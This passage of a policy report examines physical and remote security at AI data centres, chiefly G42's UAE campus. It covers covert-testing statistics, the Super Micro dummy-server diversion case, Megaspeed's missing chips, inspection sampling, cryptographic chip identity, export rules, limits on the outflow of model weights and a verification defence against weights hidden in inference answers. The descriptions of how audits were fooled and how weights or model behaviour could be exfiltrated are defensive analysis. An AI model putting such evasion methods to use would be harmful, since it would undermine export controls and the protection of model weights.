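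| GAO, 14 federal buildings, reported in 2025 | Bring in prohibited items | 13 of 27 (48 percent) | GAO |
| GAO, veterans' medical facilities, reported in 2026 | Bring in a prohibited weapon | 30 of 30 | GAO |
| GAO, veterans' medical facilities, reported in 2026 | Enter non-public areas | 8 of 16 | Government Executive |

These rates don't apply to a data centre, which perhaps a few hundred people have a reason to enter. Airports and hospitals admit thousands of strangers every day, and guards can't practically stop them all. Tests of entry to closed areas are more relevant, and testers still succeeded between 31 and 68 percent of the time. Most of the weaknesses were ordinary habits that people in data centres share, such as holding a door for the next person or not asking a stranger for a pass.

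The airport investigators also set off 25 emergency exit alarms on purpose. Security staff never responded to 10 of them, the Los Angeles Times reported. A 15-minute response time like the one in paragraph 14 gives little assurance until someone has tested it by setting off the alarm and timing the guards.

Nuclear sites, which are closed to the public and have armed guards, are a more encouraging comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks on power plants and certain fuel facilities. In 2025 it ran 33 exercises and rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Plant operators know in advance that an exercise is coming, mainly for safety reasons, so the results probably overstate how secure the plants are. They still suggest that a well-funded closed site can do far better than an airport.

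### Did repeating the tests help?

The best evidence for repeated testing is that the share of attempts in which testers got into secure airport areas fell from 68 to 40 to 31 percent. Stefani took the two later results to suggest that compliance can improve with continuous oversight, and noted that airports had responded to failures with measures such as posting guards at doors. But after the first round, different testers tested different airports. The Federal Aviation Administration also counted entries that nobody challenged, which may be a narrower measure. It had already run about 3,000 tests at 79 airports in the spring of 1999, and its testers still got in 40 percent of the time that winter.

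Almost twenty years later, *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, again found weaknesses at various access points. The inspector general kept the numbers secret, so outsiders can't tell whether airports were doing better than in 2000.

Passenger screening has a worse history. In testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2001), GAO said screeners had missed 20 percent of dangerous test objects in 1987, which officials already considered unsatisfactory. Screeners did worse as the tests became more realistic, so the rise in the miss rate to 96 percent in 2015 may partly reflect better testing. DHS OIG (2019) told Congress that checked baggage screening had not improved between its 2009 tests and a later round, despite heavy spending.

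Guards at federal buildings missed 66 percent of the items in the tests reported in 2010 and about half in 2020–23. The drop suggests progress, although the two sets of tests may have used different items and methods.

According to GAO's account, one reason the federal guard service's many tests achieved so little is that the service recorded the causes of failure too vaguely. In more than 80 percent of the cases GAO reviewed, it gave the cause as "human factor", though its own notes sometimes pointed to faulty equipment or a badly done second search. A manager can't tell from that label whether to buy a new scanner or retrain the guard. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402–0 for a bill that would make the service analyse its results in a standard way and make guard companies retrain anyone who fails (Government Executive, 2025).

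TSA identified weaknesses but was slow to fix them. Johnson found that its inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, and that eight were still open in June 2019, after 13 to 39 months. The ninth had taken two years to close. Three had waited between four and seven months before TSA decided which office was responsible. TSA had set no deadlines for the main steps, and added them only after GAO complained.

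Repeated testing seems to do little by itself. It helps when someone works out why the testers got in, has to fix the cause by a set date, and then sends testers back to try the same route. As a private operator, G42 has some advantages over TSA. It can replace a door or a guard company in weeks, without a vote in Congress, and it has far fewer doors than TSA has checkpoints.

### What a credible operator would publish

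An operator has good reason not to publish a full test report, because intruders could use it to work out where to go. The operator can still publish totals. The NRC does this for nuclear sites, where a successful attack could have much worse consequences, without explaining how the mock attackers got through.

A useful account of a data centre's penetration tests would include more than a statement that they happen regularly. It would give the number of attempts testers made at each site in the past year, broken down by broad type of route (doors, vehicle gates, deliveries, impersonation). It would also give how many attempts succeeded, how far the testers got, how long staff took to notice them, and how many guards and managers knew about the tests beforehand.

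Readers would also need to know what the testers were not allowed to do. If the rules kept them away from the loading bay or forbade them to approach staff, the result doesn't cover those routes, and the operator can say so without revealing anything sensitive. For each weakness, the operator could publish when testers found it, when it was repaired and whether a second attempt succeeded. A cautious operator could withhold these details until the repair was finished.

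It also matters who chooses the testers. G42 could let Microsoft, BIS or a tenant such as OpenAI pick the firm and the dates, and have the firm send its full report to that party and G42 at the same time. G42 would still pay, but it could no longer quietly drop a firm that kept getting in.

If testers at a data centre succeeded 31 percent of the time, as they did at the 83 airports in early 2000, the chance of their failing twelve times in a row would be about 1 percent. Twelve failed attempts would therefore be good evidence that the site was more secure than those airports or that the tests were easier. Readers could tell which only from the details of the tests.

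## Can an inspection be deceived about where the chips are?

Penetration tests do not help against an owner who ships its own chips away. Someone has to visit the site to check whether the operator still has them. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks called it very easy to verify where the chips are, at an Amazon conference in Washington in June 2025. He said they sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, though people talk as if a smuggler could carry them in a briefcase. "They don't walk out doors," he added. In March 2026, Sacks was still dismissing claims that chips sold to the UAE would be diverted, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026).

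Nobody could quietly steal a full rack from an honest owner, but a dishonest buyer can openly load the servers onto a lorry, often before anyone has assembled them into racks. A common type of AI server holds eight chips and travels in a box on a pallet. Counting servers also works only if the objects counted are real servers.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a large Californian server maker. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The allegations below come from the indictment, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

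Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

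As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which draws on the indictment. Chang allegedly helped control what the auditors could access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

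The conspirators also allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Some were in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and some of the same dummies were used again when the Commerce Department came to check in December. Before that visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the two men doing this.

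The Justice Department doesn't say whether the dummies fooled the inspectors on either occasion. The alleged reuse of the dummies suggests that the August auditors had not exposed them. The outcome of the December check is less clear, because charges followed three months later and investigators may already have known what was in the boxes.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The indictment also accuses him of lying to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. His plea is strong evidence that there was a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish every detail in the indictment or the guilt of the other two defendants. Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling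 scheme* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is due in March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Super Micro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to barred customers. The company had dismissed some employees for breaking its rules. Gerut notes that it published few details. The same month, Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents allegedly used to hide illegal server exports. They reportedly included two Super Micro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

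An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, had also cleared the company. It reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although prosecutors say the scheme was already running. Eleven transactions is a very small sample. If one transaction in ten had involved diversion, a random sample of 11 would have included none of those transactions 31 percent of the time (0.9^11), and even a reviewer who could recognise every diversion would have found nothing.

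### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker. The Singapore company bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal at the time, as Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. American officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

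A 2025 letter from US Senator Tom Cotton to the Commerce Secretary cites a New York Times report that American officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. This can be innocent, since a new site may wait months for power or cooling. But chips in boxes earn no rent and lose value quickly, so an inspector should ask why they have not been installed and open some of the boxes.

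BIS checked Megaspeed in person in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The check took place in Singapore and was voluntary. The servers under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The officials could question people and read documents, but they probably had few servers to inspect. Neither government has published what BIS found.

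Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, since 2023. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them, which left roughly 50,000 unaccounted for. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, though Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found there. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "counted every one".

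There are reasons to doubt Nvidia's count. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in finding the chips, because it had sold so many of them to Megaspeed. None of this shows that the count was wrong, but someone other than Nvidia should repeat it.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle much of the dispute if the firm published how it identified each chip and let BIS repeat some of the checks. However, Megaspeed is paying for the census while under suspicion, much as companies pay for their own penetration tests.

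Even a complete list of Nvidia's own sales might not cover everything Megaspeed has. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Bloomberg also reported that restricted Nvidia chips had been installed at a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, and traced one rack of GB300s there to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). This suggests that smugglers can move the large racks Sacks described, though it doesn't show that Megaspeed's own stock went to China.

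No government has publicly concluded that Megaspeed diverted chips. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence in February 2026 of an offence by Alice Huang, but warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information. Their investigation of the company continues. In November Malaysia was still investigating whether chips had been re-exported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

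BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in late November without waiting for the outcome, Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing covers seven companies and cites a "significant risk" of diversion, without saying that any had occurred. The data centre company DayOne then cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

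### How many servers does an inspector need to examine?

An inspector can rarely take apart every server at a large site, but a random sample can be enough. Let *f* be the share of servers that are fake, *d* the chance that the inspector recognises a fake after examining it, and *n* the number of servers examined. Each examination then exposes a fake with probability *fd*, and the chance of exposing at least one is about

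1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

Suppose 1 percent of the servers at a 10,000-server site are fake, so 100 real servers are missing. At eight chips per server, that is 800 missing chips, slightly more than the roughly 760 H100s that BIS lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

| How often the inspector recognises a fake | 300 servers examined | 1,000 examined | 3,000 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
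| Every time | 95 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| One time in ten | 26 percent | 63 percent | 95 percent |
| Never, because the inspector only reads labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a reliable test, checking 300 servers gives a 95 percent chance of catching the fraud. An inspector who recognises only one fake in ten must check about 3,000 for the same chance. Reading the labels on all 10,000 servers will not reveal the fraud if the smugglers have moved the genuine labels onto the dummies.

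The middle row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the inspector has an independent one-in-ten chance of recognising each fake. Dummies from the same workshop look alike, so an inspector who misses the first will probably miss the others. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that the inspector can recognise this kind of dummy at all, a sample of 300 exposes the fraud only 9.5 percent of the time. A larger sample can't raise that above 10 percent, so a better test would help far more.

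Large frauds are easy to catch with a good test. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, examining five at random has a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe thousands of dummies, so an inspector who picked a handful of boxes, opened them and tried to switch on the contents would very likely have found some.

The sample has to be random, so the host must not choose it. A host with 9,900 real servers and 100 fakes could show inspectors ten real ones.

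### What a reliable inspection involves

An inspector should start from a list that the operator didn't write. The manufacturer knows which serial numbers it sold, and customs records show what entered the country. The inspector picks serial numbers from these records and asks to see the matching machines. This catches missing servers as well as fake ones, whereas checking only the machines in the room can't reveal that others are missing. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really had been missing, a request to see ten at random would have had about a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

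The operator may say that a missing machine is in another warehouse. Inspectors therefore need to visit all sites at once, or record each machine electronically so that the operator cannot move it to the next site and show it again.

The inspector has to switch the servers on, which immediately exposes non-working replicas and genuine servers with their chips removed. A more careful smuggler could fit a dummy with a cheap computer that displays the expected serial numbers, so the inspector shouldn't trust what appears on the screen.

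Cryptographic identification solves this problem. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and records the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key, and uses the public key to check that the signature came from that chip. A dummy can't produce the signature because it doesn't have the secret key, and a recording of an earlier signature won't work because the number is new each time. Nvidia has built such keys into its data centre chips since the H100, mainly so that customers can check a chip before trusting it with confidential data.

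A dummy with a network connection could still pass the test by forwarding the number to the real chip in China and returning its answer. The inspector should therefore first disconnect the server from every network and look inside for a hidden transmitter. Power can be an obstacle, since a large AI server may draw around 10 kilowatts under full load and a warehouse may have few suitable sockets. But the inspector needs to run only a few machines at a time, and they can answer without running under heavy load.

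Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips were that day. The operator could ship them out the following week, which is why some officials and lawmakers want chips to report their location continuously.

Some useful checks don't require looking at servers. Company-1 in the Super Micro case is reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald calculates that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Before Super Micro shipped the servers, someone could have asked where OBON planned to run them. A call to the supposed landlord might also have exposed the false leases.

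American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, including ones from Dell and Super Micro, according to OODAloop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. A tracker can reveal a diversion without the buyer's cooperation, but only if smugglers don't find it when they repack the goods.

### Who would do the checking?

BIS has few people to carry out inspections abroad. Around 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers posted overseas, with a single officer covering Southeast Asia, and it may have somewhat more now. One is based in the UAE. These officers check many kinds of goods besides AI chips. BIS also sends investigators from the United States and can get help from embassy staff.

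An officer who spent one minute on each of 10,000 servers would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Examining 300 of them properly, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 hours. So one officer with a good test could inspect a large site in about two weeks, but could not do this regularly for every site in Southeast Asia.

BIS also has to know which sites to visit. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich called the agency "quite limited in its enforcement capability". He said that without a baseline of where data centres and their chips are, checking them is like looking for a needle in a haystack.

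The 2025 security guidelines required chip counts every February and August. These counts would have given BIS a baseline for VEUs, which it could have compared with the exports that sellers declared. If an operator had lost track of its chips, the comparison would have shown a gap similar to the one at Megaspeed. To catch a dishonest operator, BIS would still have had to inspect some of the machines.

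Six months is also a long time between reports. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say servers worth $510 million left for China within a few weeks. Anyone diverting chips in March might not have had to explain or hide the loss until August.

BIS has probably never received such a report, and the UAE rule of July 2026 does not require G42 to send any. G42 may still provide chip counts voluntarily or under an unpublished agreement.

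### Would the same trick work on a large campus?

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case supposedly stood in boxes in warehouses, where nobody expected them to be running. A working data centre is much harder to fake, because its servers consume electricity, give off heat and run programs for customers who complain when they stop. Microsoft, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes as G42's biggest customer, would soon notice if the machines it was paying for disappeared.

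Sacks's argument is therefore much stronger for the UAE campus than for a warehouse in Bangkok. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's standard racks. An inspector could walk past all of them in a day, compare the site's electricity use with what that many racks should consume, and query a random sample of chips for their IDs.

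G42 also differs from most buyers in the smuggling cases. Grunewald describes a pattern in which a little-known company orders far more chips than it has a clear business use for. G42 has large data centres and well-known customers, and its government would lose a great deal if the company were caught smuggling.

A good reputation offers only limited protection, however. Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's official cloud partners. So was Aperia, a Singapore company whose chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Liaw helped found Super Micro and sat on its board. If the charges against him are true, he got around the company's checks partly because he was senior enough to have holds on shipments lifted. A senior manager at a data centre operator could get around its checks in the same way.

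A warehouse trick could still work for some chips on the campus. No outside tenant would miss chips stored between delivery and installation, spares, or broken or outdated parts that operators have removed. No customer would notice either if chips that G42 uses itself went missing, although G42's own staff would.

Moving chips between sites creates another opportunity for deception. SemiAnalysis reports that Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, runs chips in the United States and Africa as well as the UAE, and has planned sites in France and Italy. A server that has left Abu Dhabi may therefore have gone to a legitimate site, and an inspector would have to check at the destination.

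The best time to start counting the chips is when the operator first switches them on. Commissioning of the first two buildings at the UAE–US campus is beginning, so G42 and its tenants could now record the cryptographic identity of every chip and give the list to BIS. Inspectors could later pick chips from that list at random, including any that G42 had since moved, stored or scrapped.

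## What protects computing time and model weights from people who never enter the building?

To protect computing time and model weights from remote users, the operator has to know its customers, watch what they do with the chips and control what leaves over the network. Physical inspections can confirm that every chip is in its rack, but not who is using it. Bans on staff and equipment also do little, because a tenant in Shenzhen or a hacker on another continent can get access without a staff badge or a Chinese network switch.

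### The hard drives in Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held at least 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese company the newspaper didn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data there and later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

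The four engineers carried the 80 terabytes of data in on drives because uploading it would have taken months, or 74 days even on a steady 100-megabit connection, and might have attracted attention. The finished model was small enough to download in a day. A ban on Chinese nationals might have kept the engineers out of the server hall, but a local technician could have plugged in the drives for them.

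The rental itself was apparently lawful, because BIS did not then count cloud computing as an export. In May 2025, two months after the trip, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would use their chips to train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence programmes. Nobody has reported such a purpose in this case. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, but it does not appear to have announced a violation.

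The way the company signed the contract looks worse. It first rented through a Singapore subsidiary. As checks on end users tightened, the data centre asked it to use a company registered in Malaysia, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Using a local company is legal, but lying to a chip exporter about who will use the chips can be an offence under US law. The Journal's report doesn't establish that anyone lied.

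BIS may now take a harsher view of such arrangements. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, it made assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". A court might have to decide whether some of those rentals were as lawful as the companies believed.

### Which remote use needs a licence now?

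The Malaysian rental would need a licence today if the parties knew who the customer was. If each of the 300 servers held eight H100s, their combined processing performance was about 38 million points, more than three times the limit of 12 million that BIS set in November. BIS counts computing power that a data centre provides "directly or indirectly" to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, so the limit still applies when the customer rents through front companies, although they make the customer harder to identify.

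Logging in remotely is still not an export in itself. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS narrowed its old position on cloud computing but did not abandon it. BIS regulates the movement and use of the chips.

Under the rule, BIS will consider applications case by case, so it could allow a Chinese company to rent thousands of chips. Whether the rule applies depends on where a company is based and who owns it, not on the nationality of its founders or engineers. A start-up that has moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent appears to fall outside the rule, even if its staff and servers still have close links to China.

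A customer who stays below the limit can still train an advanced model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The roughly 760 H100s that BIS allows without a licence could do the same run in five months. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian example could have done it in seven weeks.

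The exemption for commercial recommender systems is also hard to enforce, because the operator can't easily tell which kind of model a tenant is training without looking at its code or data. A shopping company and a developer of language models may both keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. A tenant could also start with a recommender system and change to something else a month later.

The rule also does not cover chips that never leave the United States, because selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia could therefore look for some in America.

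Congress has considered closing these gaps, but neither of the two main bills on remote access appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House has passed one of them, the Remote Access Security Act. The other, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, is weaker because it would only let cloud companies voluntarily report customers they suspect of misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That could help an honest provider that worries about disclosing customer information, but a provider that chooses not to look into its customers would have nothing to report.

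### Finding the real customer

Tenant screening starts with the documents a bank would ask for, such as a company's registration, its directors' passports and the names of its owners. In the Malaysian case, these would have shown a local company with three local directors. To learn more, the operator would have had to trace the offshore parent and ask who was paying, but the operator had reportedly suggested the arrangement itself.

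Resellers such as Megaspeed rent data-centre space for their own servers, then rent those servers to others. The landlord can therefore screen the reseller thoroughly without learning anything about the people using the chips.

Some warning signs are harder to fake than a company registration. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 2,400 chips cost about $42 million a year. A new company with no products and no known investors should have to explain where that money comes from. The operator can also check where people log in from, but a tenant can route its connection through another country, and the Malaysian engineers carried most of their data in suitcases instead of sending it over the network.

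G42 monitors computing levels for signs that a customer is training a large model, according to Semafor. This is technically plausible. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work at nearly full power for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals. When customers are using a finished model, demand tends to rise during the day and fall at night. An operator can see much of this from electricity use and network traffic without reading the customer's data.

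Through monitoring, the operator can see that a large job is running, but not whom it is for. A tenant can also split the work among several accounts or sites. Training has become harder to distinguish from use, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding good attempts. Most of the computing in that kind of training goes into generating answers, so from outside it can look like ordinary use.

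If Microsoft rents a whole hall from G42 and serves hundreds of customers from it, G42 sees only one tenant, so Microsoft has to find any suspicious customers. Microsoft's 2024 licence reportedly forbade training for users from China, so it should have had some system for this, but neither company has published how many customers it has turned away or how many alarms it has investigated.

### Where could a developer train and store its best model?

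BIS's 2025 security guidelines covered training in paragraph 7 and weight storage in paragraph 8. Both paragraphs applied only to the most advanced closed models, those classified under 4E091, which started at 10^26 training operations. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so about 29,000 H100s would reach that threshold in 100 days, while 760 would take about ten years.

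Under paragraph 7, a VEU needed BIS's permission to train such a model outside a group of trusted countries, or to rent out chips for training one to a company based outside them. The UAE was not in the group, so a VEU in Abu Dhabi would have needed permission to train OpenAI's next model there, although OpenAI is American. It would also have needed permission to let an Emirati company train such a model on its servers in Texas.

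BIS allowed more freedom in adapting a finished model. A VEU could fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) using up to 25 percent of the number of operations in the original training. For a model at the threshold, that is 2.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the research group Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. A VEU could run inference without limits unless the United States also restricted it at home.

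Inference requires a copy of the weights on the site, and paragraph 8 limited where that copy could be kept. Outside the trusted countries, the data centre had to be "owned or operated" by a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them, and had to comply with the guidelines on baseline security, cybersecurity and personnel by 15 January 2026. A data centre that G42 owns and Microsoft operates would have met the first condition, but one that G42 both owned and operated would not, however good its security was.

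It makes sense to separate the risks of running a model from those of training one. A site that only runs a model has to bring the weights in once and never needs to send them out, so its operator can keep the outgoing connection very narrow. A training site must eventually send out the weights it produces, and it also holds the checkpoints and training methods.

None of this restricts anyone now that BIS has abolished classification 4E091. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, adds that BIS removed the whole data centre VEU framework from the regulations. Gayed writes an investment newsletter, so that claim needs checking against the amended text. If he is right, the paragraphs no longer have any VEU status to govern.

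### How slowly must data leave?

Paragraph 15 has the most specific protection for weights. An operator had to follow the US National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems, keep logs of how customers used models, and store the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data. BIS also capped the data leaving through each interface, and required a narrow interface wherever a full copy of the weights could get out within six months. Such an interface might accept only a question and return only the model's answer.

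The critical speed is simply the size of the weights, *W*, divided by the time, *T*:

*R* = *W* / *T*

Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for one terabyte *R* is 10^12 / 15,768,000, or about 63,000 bytes a second. Any interface that can send data faster than this has to be narrow and reviewed.

| Size of the copy | Speed at which it leaves in six months |
|---|---|
| 250 gigabytes | 16 kilobytes a second |
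| 500 gigabytes | 32 kilobytes a second |
| 1 terabyte | 63 kilobytes a second |
| 2 terabytes | 127 kilobytes a second |

It isn't obvious which row to use, because a thief could shrink the model before sending it. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding the weights to 4 bits would cut the model to a quarter of its size but make it work somewhat less well. An operator that used the full terabyte in its calculation would then lose a usable copy in six weeks. BIS didn't specify whether to count the original or the smallest copy worth stealing, but counting the smallest copy is much safer.

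Read literally, the rule also applies to each interface separately. Ten interfaces that each send 60 kilobytes a second would all stay below the critical speed but could together leak a terabyte in 19 days. An operator therefore also needs a limit on the total.

Such limits cause little trouble for ordinary office connections, but they are harder to apply to the interface that serves customers. A token, the unit in which language models process text, is about four bytes of English, so 63 kilobytes a second is about 16,000 tokens a second. A large site might produce a million tokens a second, or 4 megabytes, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in less than three days. The operator can't slow this traffic without turning away customers, so it has to make sure that the traffic really consists of answers.

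An attacker who controls the server might hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) tests a defence in which a separate, trusted computer repeats a sample of the model's work and checks whether the answers match. Tiny rounding differences can change a word, so even honest answers don't always match exactly, but this leaves little room for hidden information. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200, which would turn the three days in the example above into about a year and a half. However, the tested models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the defence fails if the attacker can also take over the checking computer or send data by another route.

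Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights, a measure it announced when it tightened its security in May 2025. Its reasoning is the same as BIS's: the files are large, so a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft.

Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from imitating a model, though. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the answers would fit in about 64 gigabytes. A model trained on them can gain some of Claude's abilities without copying its weights. Paragraph 15 required operators to protect their interfaces against "model extraction attacks", and the main defence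 is again to find out who the customers are.

### G42's assurance framework

In February 2026 G42 announced a monitoring system that could become the most ambitious at any foreign AI site. The UAE had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors, on 15 January (Middle East AI News, *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*). G42 wants other Pax Silica members to be able to copy the system.

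Under the plan, G42 would verify where its American chips are and who physically controls them. It would use cryptography to track what the chips are doing. The results would go into a "Common Operating Picture", a military term for one up-to-date display that everyone involved relies on. G42 would also set up channels for dealing with regulators.

Most of this was a plan when G42 announced it. G42 described its "intent to develop and implement" the framework and gave no completion date. It described its older Regulated Technology Environment as already in place, with access controls, staff screening, logging and continuous monitoring. G42 does not appear to have announced since that the location checks or the cryptographic tracking are running.

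G42's promised "token-level tracking" is also hard to assess because the company doesn't define it. It may mean counting the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That would suit a service in which G42 runs the model itself, but it would work less well for a tenant that rents bare servers and installs its own software, since G42 would not normally see the tokens. "Token" can also mean a digital pass that authorises a job, and blocking any job without one would give much stronger control.

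G42 hasn't said who would control the data, but presumably G42 would, since it would build the system and run it in its own data centres. Regulators would then see only what G42 collected and chose to pass on. Middle East AI News presents continuous tracking as an improvement on periodic audits. It would be faster, but an operator trying to deceive BIS could alter a display more easily than it could move a hall full of servers before an inspection.

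A few design choices would make the shared data much more convincing. BIS or Nvidia could query the chips directly, without going through G42's software. The chips could sign each report with their own keys, so that anyone could detect a changed number. Each report could also include a code calculated from the previous report, so that G42 could not delete a week of unfavourable reports unnoticed. G42's announcement is compatible with all of these choices but doesn't commit the company to any of them.

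### Can a chip prove where it is and keep a secret?

The location checks time the random-number test that inspectors can use to identify a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The nearest part of China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there to a server in Abu Dhabi would take at least 13 milliseconds.

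A server can check roughly how far away a chip is by timing its replies. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in China can't appear to be close to a server in Abu Dhabi, although a slow network can make a chip that hasn't been moved look far away. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended this method over satellite positioning, which works poorly indoors and is easier to fake. The servers have to be near the chips and under the control of someone other than the data centre's operator.

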